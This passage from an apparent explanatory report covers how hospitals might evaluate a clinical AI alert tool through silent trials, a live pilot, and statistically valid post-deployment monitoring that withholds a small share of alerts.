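Hospitals have little guidance on when a silent trial has gone well enough to proceed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that these trials vary widely and have no formal standard, so researchers should write down their own criteria before they see the results. In the United States, researchers also need an ethics board to decide whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*.

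The live pilot would show whether staff answer the alerts, how much extra work the alerts create and how many patients each hospital can contribute. It would be too small to measure any effect on deaths. The researchers can include the pilot patients in the main trial if they change nothing after the pilot and have not compared outcomes between the arms.

If the trial shows a benefit, hospitals will still need to know whether it lasts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that monitoring should use formal statistical tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

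Randomly hiding 5% of alerts would provide a comparison group for such tests. Hospitals could not use this group to keep confirming the effect on deaths, because detecting the 10% reduction again would take more than two million flagged patients. But a health system with 10,000 flagged patients a year could detect a difference of about six or seven percentage points in the share who received antibiotics within three hours. If the trial had found such a difference and it later disappeared, staff would have either stopped acting on the alerts or begun treating patients just as quickly without them.
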